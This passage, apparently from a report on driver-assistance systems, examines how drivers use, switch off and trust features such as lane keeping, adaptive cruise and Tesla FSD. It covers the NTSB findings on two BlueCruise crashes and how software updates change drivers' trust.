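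| Make | Cars checked | Lane warning or prevention on | Prevention on, where fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% |

In the 2023 survey, 87% of cars had a lane system on, up from 51% in the earlier survey. That rise overstates the change in drivers' behaviour because Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the 2023 sample. Giving each make equal weight lowers the 2023 figure to 77%. Some of the increase is real, since use of lane departure prevention rose in Ford, Honda and Volvo cars between the two surveys.

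Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars that let owners turn it off and saved the setting. Most newer cars from these makes no longer allow this. The Ford F-150 pickup still does, because owners may attach equipment such as a plough to the front. The system was off in 14% of the F-150s, but some of those owners may have trusted it and needed to disable it for work.

People seem to switch warnings off mainly because they find them annoying. Many lane alerts are technically correct but useless, because the driver has changed lanes on purpose without signalling. Sounds are especially unpopular. Cox and colleagues describe a large field study in which drivers who could choose between a beep and a vibrating seat preferred the seat by nine to one. In their own survey, 70% of cars with speed warnings had at least the visual warning on, but only 14% of those that could also sound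 an alert had the sound on. Factory settings probably explain part of this gap, since a Mazda manual says the warnings are off by default, and just 2% of Mazdas had the sound on.

Drivers are also less likely to turn off a feature when doing so takes effort. Lane systems were on in 93% of cars where the control was in a settings menu and 81% of those with a button. After adjusting for make and other differences, the menu systems were 15% more likely to be on. Aimee Cox, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) that the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

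High activation rates are therefore weak evidence of trust. An owner who dislikes the lane alerts but can't find the menu to turn them off looks the same in these surveys as one who values them. Some Mazdas also have a button that disables several assistance features for the rest of the trip. A driver could press it every morning, and the car would still count as having its lane system on.

The 2023 survey gives a rough indication of whether disuse grows with experience. The lane system was 2% less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, but 2% more likely to be on for each additional year of vehicle age. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year, these differences nearly cancel out. Because the researchers saw each car only once, the figures compare different owners and do not show when anyone switched a system off.

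### Partial automation that drivers leave off

Owners use lane centring less than drivers' stated interest in it suggests. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 1,010 US drivers for *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* and found that 80% wanted to use it, with more preferring a hands-on version (36%) than a hands-free one (27%).

*Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,267 people who had bought a car with driver assistance in the past five years. About 40% of those with adaptive cruise control used it on most or almost all drives, and the share was the same for lane centring. But 25% of those with adaptive cruise control rarely or never used it, as did 30% of those with lane centring. The sample came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so these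 percentages may not hold for owners in general.

Distrust probably doesn't explain all of this disuse, since 79% of buyers agreed that they could trust ACC. Some owners may drive mostly on streets where they see little use for it. Among owners who said their ACC worked in stop-and-go traffic, 39% rarely or never used it there. Others may not know they have the features, since about one buyer in ten was unsure whether their car had ACC and one in six was unsure about lane centring. People who enjoy driving may also leave both features off, and researchers looking only at usage records can't tell them apart from people who are afraid of the automated steering.

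The survey also does not separate owners who gave up from those who never started. Mason and colleagues cite interviews in which Novakazi and others identified a group of "skeptics" among Volvo Cars employees. These people found the features unreliable, so they neither trusted nor used them. They had evidently judged the performance themselves or heard about it from others. The interviewers chose employees for their patterns of use, so the interviews do not show how common this group is. Drivers in all three groups of the Volvo trial used Pilot Assist less as the month went on, which suggests that some disuse begins soon after people try a system.

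Used-car buyers seem to use the features about as much as new-car buyers do. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022) found that used-car buyers knew less about the features and trusted them less, and warned that they might use them less too. But in the survey by Mason and colleagues, the two groups reported similar use. In the dealership checks by Cox and colleagues, cars that had changed hands were about as likely as others to have their lane systems on. Cox and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because sellers more often show new-car buyers how to turn the systems off. A used-car buyer may keep the previous owner's settings.

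### Paying to keep the system

Subscriptions provide another measure of disuse, because owners must decide whether the system is worth its price. In April, GM (2026) reported that more than half of Super Cruise drivers used it at least weekly and nearly 85% at least monthly. Yet only 30–40% of customers had a paid plan after their three prepaid years ended. Auto123's undated article *Super Cruise Could Earn GM $2 Billion a Year Within 5 Years* gave an earlier figure of 20%, so renewals seem to have improved. Subscription Insider pointed out that counting prepaid subscribers can make a service look more popular than its renewal rate does.

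These numbers are compatible because they cover different people. The usage figures may include many recent buyers whose plans are still prepaid, and exclude people who have lost access. Owners deciding whether to renew have older cars, and some may have bought them used and never chosen Super Cruise.

Price is one reason not to renew. Super Cruise costs about $40 a month, according to InsideEVs. GM customers used it on 28.7 million trips in the past year, in a fleet that grew by about 70% to nearly 750,000 cars. That is roughly 40 to 50 trips per car, so an owner with average use would pay $10 to $12 per trip. A daily highway commuter might find the subscription worthwhile, but an owner who trusts the system just as much and uses it only for occasional long journeys might not.

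Tesla's figures show how many owners sign up for Full Self-Driving, but not how many stop using it. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that three-quarters of Tesla's North American deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included the system, up from 55% in the second. Tesla counted 1.74 million subscriptions worldwide, but about half of them were one-time purchases, so an owner who paid once and has not used the system for a year still counts as a subscriber.

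The rise in sign-ups may also have causes other than trust. Since Tesla ended Autopilot on new US cars, buyers who want any lane centring have had to pay for Full Self-Driving. Tesla has not disclosed how long monthly subscribers stay, though it says it will publish cancellation rates. These rates would be more useful for studying trust if Tesla also reported how much people used the system before cancelling. A gradual decline in use would suggest lost interest, while heavy use followed by a sudden stop might point to a frightening failure or a change in the owner's finances.

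### When disuse is a loss

An owner who turns off automatic emergency braking gives up a large safety benefit. In an analysis by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government share data, cars with the feature had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes (summarised in MITRE, 2025). The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models. The analysis drew on data for about 98 million vehicles, according to NHTSA. Turning the feature off might stop a car from braking at shadows, but if these averages apply, it would also roughly double the owner's risk of hitting the car in front.

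Drivers seem to give up less safety by turning off lane departure warning. Cox and colleagues cite estimates that it reduces the relevant crashes by 3–11%. The studies behind these estimates generally compare cars with and without the feature, whether or not drivers had it on, so they may underestimate the benefit of keeping it on. If half of the equipped cars had it off, an 11% reduction across all of them would imply a reduction of about 22% among those with it on. This assumes that drivers who keep the warning on are otherwise no safer than those who turn it off, which may be wrong.

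IIHS found little evidence that partial automation adds any safety benefit beyond that of the crash avoidance features sold with it. Its clearest evidence for this conclusion comes from BMWs and Nissans that had been on the road for years. In insurance data, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

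Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower front-to-rear crash rates in police records, but their headlights, or differences between the drivers, may explain much of the result. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rates were 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with ACC as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's Jessica Cicchino found that the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on low-speed roads, where drivers would seldom use it. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights that IIHS rated acceptable rather than poor.

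David Harkey of IIHS concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That description may be too strong for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which IIHS associates with longer following distances and less tailgating. BMWs and Minis with ACC had 25% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer. The records did not show whether the automation was on during a crash, and newer systems may perform better.

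On current evidence, an owner who stops using lane centring probably loses some comfort and little safety. Owners who tended to pick up their phone whenever the car was steering may even be safer without it. The more worrying case is an owner who is frustrated with lane centring and also turns off emergency braking, because they now distrust everything the car does by itself.

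## Whether reliance matches what the system can do

When owners keep using partial automation, it matters most whether their reliance on it matches how well it handles the conditions. A driver with well-calibrated reliance would use it freely on a clear, dry highway, watch it more closely in rain or roadworks, and switch it off where it often fails.

### Road type, weather and traffic

Drivers seem to know broadly which conditions suit the automation. The new users who commuted in borrowed cars in Utah used it less in poor conditions, and Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey felt most comfortable looking away on highways with free-flowing traffic.

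Some of this pattern comes from the car's restrictions rather than the driver's judgment. BlueCruise offers its hands-free mode only in Blue Zones, so a Ford owner can't use that mode on a city street, however much they trust it. Autopilot had looser limits on where drivers could use it, and its users were less selective about roads.

An approved map also can't show everything that happens on a road. According to the NTSB, closed or narrowed lanes usually prevent hands-free BlueCruise, but a work zone alone does not. Drivers could therefore be wrong to take the hands-free icon as a sign that conditions are good.

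In heavy traffic, it is harder to judge whether drivers' reliance matches what the system can do. Wang and Zhou cite field tests of seven production cruise systems, all of which were "string-unstable", meaning that a small slowdown grows as it passes down a line of cars using the system. Other studies they cite found that automated cars responded later than human drivers but kept longer gaps, which may compensate for the delay. A driver who switches ACC off in stop-and-go traffic may therefore be responding to a real weakness, though at low speed that weakness is probably more unpleasant than dangerous.

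High speed is more worrying because the car needs much more distance to stop and its sensors must recognise a hazard from further away. Drivers who matched their reliance to the system's abilities would be especially careful about using it at high speed.

### Speeding with the automation on

Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, used MIT's AVT recordings to compare how people drove with and without automation. Toyota's safety research centre helped fund the study. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month each, and 12 drove a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, covering about 38,000 miles in total. The researchers counted a driver as speeding after at least three consecutive seconds above the limit.

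On controlled-access highways, stretches of speeding lasted 2.9 times as long with the automation on as in manual driving (95% interval 2.7 to 3.1). Drivers also exceeded the limit by about 1.3 times as much, but this difference is small in practice. Drivers who were speeding on these roads averaged roughly 4 mph over the limit, so the automation added about 1 mph.

Much of the difference in duration may come from how cruise control works. Someone driving manually at around 68 mph in a 65 mph zone will sometimes drift below the limit, which splits their speeding into shorter stretches. ACC set to 68 holds that speed until the traffic or the driver changes it, so the speeding lasts longer at much the same average speed. Drivers also tend to use automation in free-flowing traffic, where they have more opportunity to speed. Gershon and colleagues acknowledge that the automation may not be the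 cause.

The study also doesn't show that drivers set higher speeds as they came to trust the system, because it tracked weekly changes by type of car, not by whether the automation was on. On residential roads, Tesla drivers exceeded the limit by 1.39 times as much as Cadillac drivers in the second week and 1.85 times as much in the fourth. Cadillac's Super Cruise did not work on those roads, and the Tesla drivers may instead have been getting used to a fast electric car.

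Still, the results don't suggest that drivers were more cautious about speed when relying on the automation. Even a small increase could matter if it crosses a threshold the driver doesn't know about. If the commuter with the Mach-E sets her speed to 68 mph instead of 64, the ACC will no longer slow for stationary vehicles, and she couldn't tell this from how the car drives on an ordinary day.

### What drivers know about the limits

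Drivers can adjust to a weakness only if they know about it or notice signs of it. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China, where some cars can also change lanes and overtake by themselves. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how well they knew ACC and lane centring, the newer functions, and the systems' limitations. Only 27 (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of ACC and lane centring. Respondents generally knew little about lane centring or the newer functions.

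Knowledge, experience, age, personality and brand of car all helped to predict how much people trusted the systems. This suggests that using a system may change drivers' trust even when they don't learn its limits. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show how anyone's knowledge or trust changed over time.

Newer functions may be harder to learn from experience. Huang and colleagues point out that a driver can judge ACC by watching what the car does, but has to be aware of the surrounding traffic to judge an automatic lane change. A driver might think ten lane changes went smoothly without realising that two of them forced someone behind to brake.

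Surveys have found that many owners of adaptive cruise control (ACC) don't fully understand its limitations. DeGuzman and Donmez found that 47% of owners had false beliefs about ACC, such as that it would have no difficulty with curvy roads or stationary vehicles. Dickie and Boyle found that only 42% of ACC owners knew about all three of the limitations in their survey. The others were more willing to use ACC in situations it could not handle, which is fairly direct evidence that not knowing the limitations leads to misplaced reliance.

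Understanding ACC also seems to help drivers when it fails. In a simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues, drivers who understood ACC well responded faster when it failed to detect an object ahead.

### Why clean miles prove little

Drivers can learn about a system's frequent problems from experience, but experience is a poor guide to rare ones. Suppose a system has a serious failure once every 10,000 miles on average, and each driver uses it for 1,000 miles a month. The expected number of failures per driver over six months is 0.6. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, about 55% of these drivers (e^(−0.6)) would see no serious failure in that time.

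A much worse system could also produce a perfect record. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a driver would have only a 5% chance of such a record. The chance of seeing no failures when three are expected is e^(−3), or about 5%, so after 6,000 miles without a failure the bound is three failures per 6,000 miles, or one per 2,000. The driver therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate nearly five times that of the system she has.

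| Months of use | Miles with the system on | Chance of seeing no failure | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 1 per 330 miles |
| 6 | 6,000 | 55% | 1 per 2,000 miles |
| 12 | 12,000 | 30% | 1 per 4,000 miles |
| 24 | 24,000 | 9% | 1 per 8,000 miles |
| 30 | 30,000 | 5% | 1 per 10,000 miles |

Miles driven without a failure are some evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose a driver starts out thinking it equally likely that the system fails once in 10,000 miles or once in 100,000. Six months without a failure should lower her estimate of the chance that she has the less reliable system from 50% to 37%. If she now feels sure that she has the more reliable one, she is much more confident than the evidence justifies.

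Real failures tend to cluster in particular driving conditions. The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control has trouble with stationary vehicles at high speed, so a commuter who rarely exceeds 50 mph could drive for years before encountering this 65 mph limit on her first long trip.

Experience may even mislead drivers about Ford's restriction. When traffic ahead brakes to a halt, the sensors have usually detected it while it was still moving, so the restriction doesn't apply. A driver whose car has stopped behind hundreds of queues could reasonably conclude that it will stop for any stationary car, including one the sensors never detected moving.

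Carmakers can learn much more by combining many drivers' records. A thousand drivers who each cover 6,000 miles should experience about 600 failures between them. A carmaker that records these failures can know about a danger that most of its customers have never seen.

Rare failures are harder to learn about and harder to catch. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched brief clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of video to judge them with 80% accuracy. In another experiment, where only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards.

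### The San Antonio crash

In two separate crashes in early 2024, drivers using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Both were in 2022 Mach-Es, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the crash.

On the night of 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home from San Antonio to Houston on Interstate 10. He was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when he hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The crash killed the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal limit. This may explain why he had stopped, but investigators could not confirm it. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

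The Ford driver was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1 second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

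The driver monitor rated him attentive for all five of those seconds, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after a driver looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never get a warning.

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, expects monitors to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30, and to restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A monitor that met this standard would probably have warned him about his repeated short glances. That warning might not have prevented the crash, since he had already received two.

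The driver had bought the car new, and its odometer read 11,970 miles. The NTSB concluded from his mileage and what he told Ford that he was familiar with BlueCruise. His lawyer declined an interview on his behalf, and the NTSB did not report how many of his miles he had driven with the system on. Even if he had used it for all of them, he would have had a 30% chance of never seeing a failure that happens, on average, once every 10,000 miles.

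Twice earlier in the trip, the car had prompted him to hold the wheel when hands-free mode ended, and each time he did so within two seconds.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police report, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing both men. One had been standing beside the cars, and the other was getting out.

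She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. At her speed, the road's shape allowed a clear view of the Elantra for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her may also have blocked her view until it swerved out of the lane. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a test found cannabis in her blood.

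Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned her to look at the road. But for the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. A photograph it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated the woman's position in another Mach-E, with a test driver looking at a phone. The monitor consistently classified looks at the phone as looks through the windscreen. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object held above the wheel. The woman was probably using her phone, but investigators never obtained it, and network records show no call or text at the time of the crash.

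The car's other sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, which would have been too late even if the driver received it.

Investigators learned almost nothing about her past use of BlueCruise. They could not interview her, and the car was registered to someone else with the same surname. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB suspects that she held the phone where she did to avoid warnings, which would mean she had learned a weakness in the safeguards. But she may just have found that position convenient.

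### What the investigators concluded

When NTSB (2026) announced its findings in March, it said that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes. It gave these probable causes:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, likely by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance | Alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance and misuse |
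| Contributing factors | The car could not detect and respond to the Honda, which had stopped in a travel lane | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's system allowed this in a work zone |

The drivers' behaviour suggests overreliance but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured their trust and people also look at screens and drive drunk in ordinary cars. The inference is stronger for the San Antonio driver, because officers found no sign that he was intoxicated. Someone steering by hand who looked at the road for only one second in five would probably soon drift out of the lane, so the automation at least made it easier for him to look away.

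Alcohol makes the Philadelphia driver's reliance harder to interpret. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people are buying these systems "with the plan of using it to help them drive home drunk" (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). One crash cannot show how common this is. Drivers who did this would rely on the car most when they were least able to supervise it.

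Both crashes happened on highways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, so in that broad sense the drivers were using BlueCruise where it works best. Their reliance didn't match the car's abilities when it came to speed, darkness and stationary vehicles, none of which stopped the hands-free mode from working.

Even a careful owner might not have known about this. The manual left out the 65 mph rule for ACC and said the car's collision warning and emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles up to its maximum speed, though it cautioned that darkness could reduce their performance. The Mach-E also did well in independent tests of these features, but the fastest test with a stopped car was at about 50 mph.

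The NTSB made six new recommendations, two of them for Ford's new vehicles. It asked Ford to make its driver monitor warn about repeated short glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked that BlueCruise require emergency braking to be on and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

Three recommendations were for NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, more data recording and automatic crash notification in new Level 2 cars. The last was for the US Department of Transportation to provide guidelines that would include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Those speed limits would address the mismatch most directly. None of the six recommendations specifically covers Ford telling existing owners about the 65 mph rule.

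Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Funk reported. The Philadelphia driver was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and her case had no trial date in April 2026.

Better emergency braking could also narrow the gap by making cars able to do more of what drivers already expect. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to 90 mph, they will have to start braking, but not necessarily stop in time.

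The NTSB calculated how this might have affected the San Antonio crash. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for a 74 mph impact and less than 1% for a 39 mph one.

### What Tesla's crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Tesla had reported 2,439 by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. No other carmaker had reported more than 99.

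These counts do not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through data its cars sent wirelessly. The data Ford collected from its cars did not include whether the airbags had deployed. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said it was unfair to judge Tesla's system worse because of its high count, since the company is much better at reporting crashes.

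A hypothetical example shows how misleading counts of reported crashes could be. Company A's customers drive 5 billion miles with its system on and have 2,000 crashes, all of which it reports. Company B's customers drive 100 million miles with its system on and have 100 crashes, but it learns of and reports only 20. Company A has reported 100 times as many crashes, even though its customers crash less often, once every 2.5 million miles rather than once every million.

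Nobody can do this calculation for the real companies, because NHTSA does not require them to report how many miles people drive with the systems on. The NTSB recommended such a requirement in 2017 and closed the recommendation in 2026, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. Total mileage alone would not allow a fair comparison, since some systems work mainly on highways and others also work in cities, where driving is more complicated.

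The reports establish that people continue to die in crashes with these systems on, and they can help investigators choose which cases to examine. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) described three more US filings related to deaths and said that redactions in the federal records raised questions about what the public can learn from them.

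 In all three crashes, the filings listed Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged.

To judge whether a driver's reliance was misplaced, a reader would need to know the type of road, the speed, the weather, the software version and what the driver was doing. Without those details, the reader can't distinguish a driver who used the system where it often performs poorly from one whose system failed on an easy road. The 30-second rule makes this harder, because a report can also cover a driver who had already taken over steering before the crash.

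## What happens to trust when the software changes

The software version matters to drivers as well as to crash investigators. Suppose the commuter with the Mach-E has driven 6,000 uneventful miles with one version of BlueCruise, and her car installs another overnight. The update arrives wirelessly, so she doesn't visit a dealer and nobody explains what changed. She trusts the car as much in the morning as she did the evening before, but she developed that trust while using the old version.

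All 6,000 miles are still evidence about the car's braking if the new version brakes exactly as the old one did, but they may be very weak evidence if Ford has rewritten the braking software. From 500 uneventful miles with the new version alone, she could rule out only failure rates above about one per 170 miles, by the same arithmetic that gave one per 2,000 for the old version. She would probably feel much surer than that, because she would think of all her miles as a single record with the same car.

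### What an update can change

Some updates, such as the one Tesla released in early 2022 to reduce phantom braking, improve the driving. The main risk afterwards is that drivers will trust the system too little. An owner who has given up on the feature, or who takes over before every shaded bridge, won't see the improvement.

Other updates make the car worse at something it used to do well, which engineers call a regression. Regressions are more dangerous because they affect places where drivers have learned to relax. If the commuter's car has handled a curve well for a year, she has some reason to feel confident there. If an update then makes the car worse at that curve, the same trust could be far too high.

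A carmaker can also change where the system works. For example, GM extended Super Cruise from divided highways to some secondary roads. Drivers may trust the system on the new roads as much as they came to trust it on easier ones.

An update may also change only the alerts. The car then steers and brakes as it did before, but drivers may not realise this. Version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) reportedly reduced unnecessary prompts, and an owner who noticed fewer of them might conclude that the car's driving had improved.

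Many updates combine several of these changes, which makes their effects hard to study. In the Volvo trial, the second of the two updates also coincided with changes in training and recruitment, which made its effects harder to isolate.

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards through an over-the-air software update. The update was meant to change how drivers supervised the car, not how it steered or braked. It made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

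The recall could therefore have been a good test of whether safeguards change drivers' behaviour when the way the system drives stays the same. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Some cars had crashed after receiving it, and the regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Crashes in updated cars don't by themselves show that the update failed, because some would have happened even if it had halved the crash rate. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, because the owners who most dislike being told to watch the road are probably the least likely to accept stricter supervision and the most likely to undo it.

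### Full Self-Driving up to version 15

Tesla first gave a test version of FSD to a few customers in October 2020. Since then it has replaced large parts of the software several times.

| Version | First reached customers | An important change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | July 2021 | Relied on cameras without radar |
| 11 | 2022–23 | Took over highway driving from the older Autopilot software |
| 12 | Early 2024 | A neural network replaced most of the hand-written rules for city driving |
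| 13 | Late 2024 | Ran only on newer hardware |
| 14 | October 2025 | Much longer stretches without a driver stepping in |
| 15 | November 2026 | A new vision system and a much larger claimed gain in safety |

Version 11 may have been the most confusing update for owners deciding how much to trust the system, because those with years of highway experience on Autopilot were now using different software on the same highways. Version 12 affected owners whose trust depended on knowing how the system worked, because a neural network learns from examples rather than following rules they could look up.

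Tesla also releases many smaller updates. Version 14.3.3 began reaching owners in June 2026 and version 14.3.13 in late October. If Tesla numbered its releases consecutively, it released one about every two weeks. An owner who received all of them and drove 1,000 miles a month on FSD would cover fewer than 500 miles on each version.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) interprets the unchanged notes as a sign that Tesla was quietly fixing bugs. That may be right, but an owner who sees the same notes for both versions can't tell from them whether the car will behave differently.

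The first customers received version 15 of Tesla's FSD on 21 November, with a wider release planned for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Tesla says it upgraded every part of the driving network and improved the critical intervention rate, a measure of how often a human has to step in, by 25 times. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline. Electrek estimates that this improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions.

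Some changes in version 15 could easily mislead an owner who hasn't heard about them. The car now slows down for speed cameras, according to *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026). A driver who doesn't know this might mistake the slowing for phantom braking, press the accelerator, and trust the car less, even though Tesla intended the car to slow down.

Publicity about new software could raise drivers' trust in it. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that Tesla's robotaxis run the same version as customers' cars, and notes that customers must still supervise theirs. An owner who hears that the software can drive a taxi may reasonably wonder why it needs supervision in their own car. But the two services may differ in operating area, support and margin for error even if they share a software version.

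### One name on different hardware

Two Teslas can both have FSD and drive quite differently. The first release of version 15 went only to recent Model Ys in the United States and Canada. Version 15 needs the hardware Tesla calls HW4, according to *特斯拉FSDv15和v14比，实际驾驶体验差多少啊？* (座舱笔记, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article. Cars from 2023 or earlier with the previous computer, HW3, stay on a reduced version called v14 Lite. In October, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about HW3 upgrades on its earnings call, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

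Drivers also form opinions of the software from what other people tell and show them. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker distrusted FSD largely because of what her husband had told her. Another followed testers who posted videos and would not use FSD until they were using it successfully. An HW3 owner who did the same today might watch dozens of successful drives on version 15 and then trust a car that can't run that version.

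Distrust can also become outdated when the software improves. Jerry Reynolds, a radio host who reviews cars, took calls in August from two regular FSD users who told him he was wrong about it. In *Self-Driving Cars?* (2026), he concedes that he was probably too dismissive at times and that recent tests found enormous improvement over the versions he had tried, but he still worries about complacency.

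Official records also lag behind the software. When NHTSA began investigating FSD's traffic violations in October 2025, it had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 reported injuries. Version 14 had only started reaching customers that month, so nearly all of these incidents must have involved earlier versions. Although they justify an investigation, they are weak evidence of how often version 15 runs red lights.

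### What owners say about new versions

The FSD users interviewed in 2022 had received many updates, and some said these increased their trust. One said they trusted the technology more with each update and had clapped in the car when it managed unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Another trusted version 10 more than version 9 because it showed more on the screen. A better display can help a driver see what the car has detected, but it doesn't show that the car will respond correctly.

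Other users had experienced regressions after updates. One complained that "when they introduce something new, something else breaks", and said the resulting manoeuvres caused anxiety. This driver had learned to be wary after each update, but that doesn't help them predict which manoeuvre will be worse this time.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found words about updates near words for high trust 167 times and near words for low trust five times, the widest gap for any factor they examined. The gap was much smaller for safety, where update words appeared 180 times near words for feeling safe and 102 times near words for feeling unsafe. The trust result looks inflated, because the list of update words included "improved" and "improvement", which people tend to use when they are pleased. The safety result fits the interviews better, since the same series of updates reassured some drivers and worried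 others.

Release notes seem to affect how drivers feel as well as what they know. One interviewee said that "reading the long list of improvements has a high impact" on their perception of safety. That driver could feel safer before trying the new version. Notes that list only improvements are likely to raise trust even when the update also makes something worse, which the carmaker may not yet know about.

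In an early survey for Dikmen's University of Waterloo thesis, most Tesla drivers said they checked several sources when their software changed. They looked online rather than in the owner's manual. But these drivers were early adopters, who are more likely to read about each release. Now that most new Tesla buyers in North America get FSD, the typical user may pay much less attention to updates.

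### Whether drivers understand an update

Researchers at the University of Iowa tested how software updates affect trust in a project sponsored by Toyota's safety research centre. Minnesota's transport department summarises the work in *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024). Ninety-six people used ACC in a driving simulator, then received an update that added either pedestrian detection or a traffic-jam feature. Pedestrian detection was a fairly simple addition that could brake for the driver. The traffic-jam feature was more complicated and changed the driver's role by automating more of the driving.

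In the first part of the project, drivers got no training in the new features. The complicated update left larger gaps in their understanding, which made the system hard to use safely. Drivers who experienced the traffic-jam feature understood it better, while those who experienced pedestrian detection became more confident that they understood it.

Drivers' confidence was not correlated with their understanding of either feature. This is a serious problem for any carmaker that relies on owners to ask for help, because the owners who most need an explanation may not think they need one.

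In the second part, the researchers tested educational material that explained the driver's responsibilities. It helped with the complicated update, but with the simple one it may have made people less confident in their understanding. That isn't necessarily harmful, since their confidence had not been a good sign of how well they understood. It could do harm, though, if drivers became so unsure about pedestrian detection that they switched it off.

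Kim's 2024 dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined what drivers carry over from the old system. Unchanged features were associated with better understanding of the new system, and inconsistent information with more difficulty. A small change to a familiar feature could therefore cause more trouble than an entirely new feature. For example, if a button used to switch off both steering and speed control and now switches off only the steering, a driver may confidently do the wrong thing.

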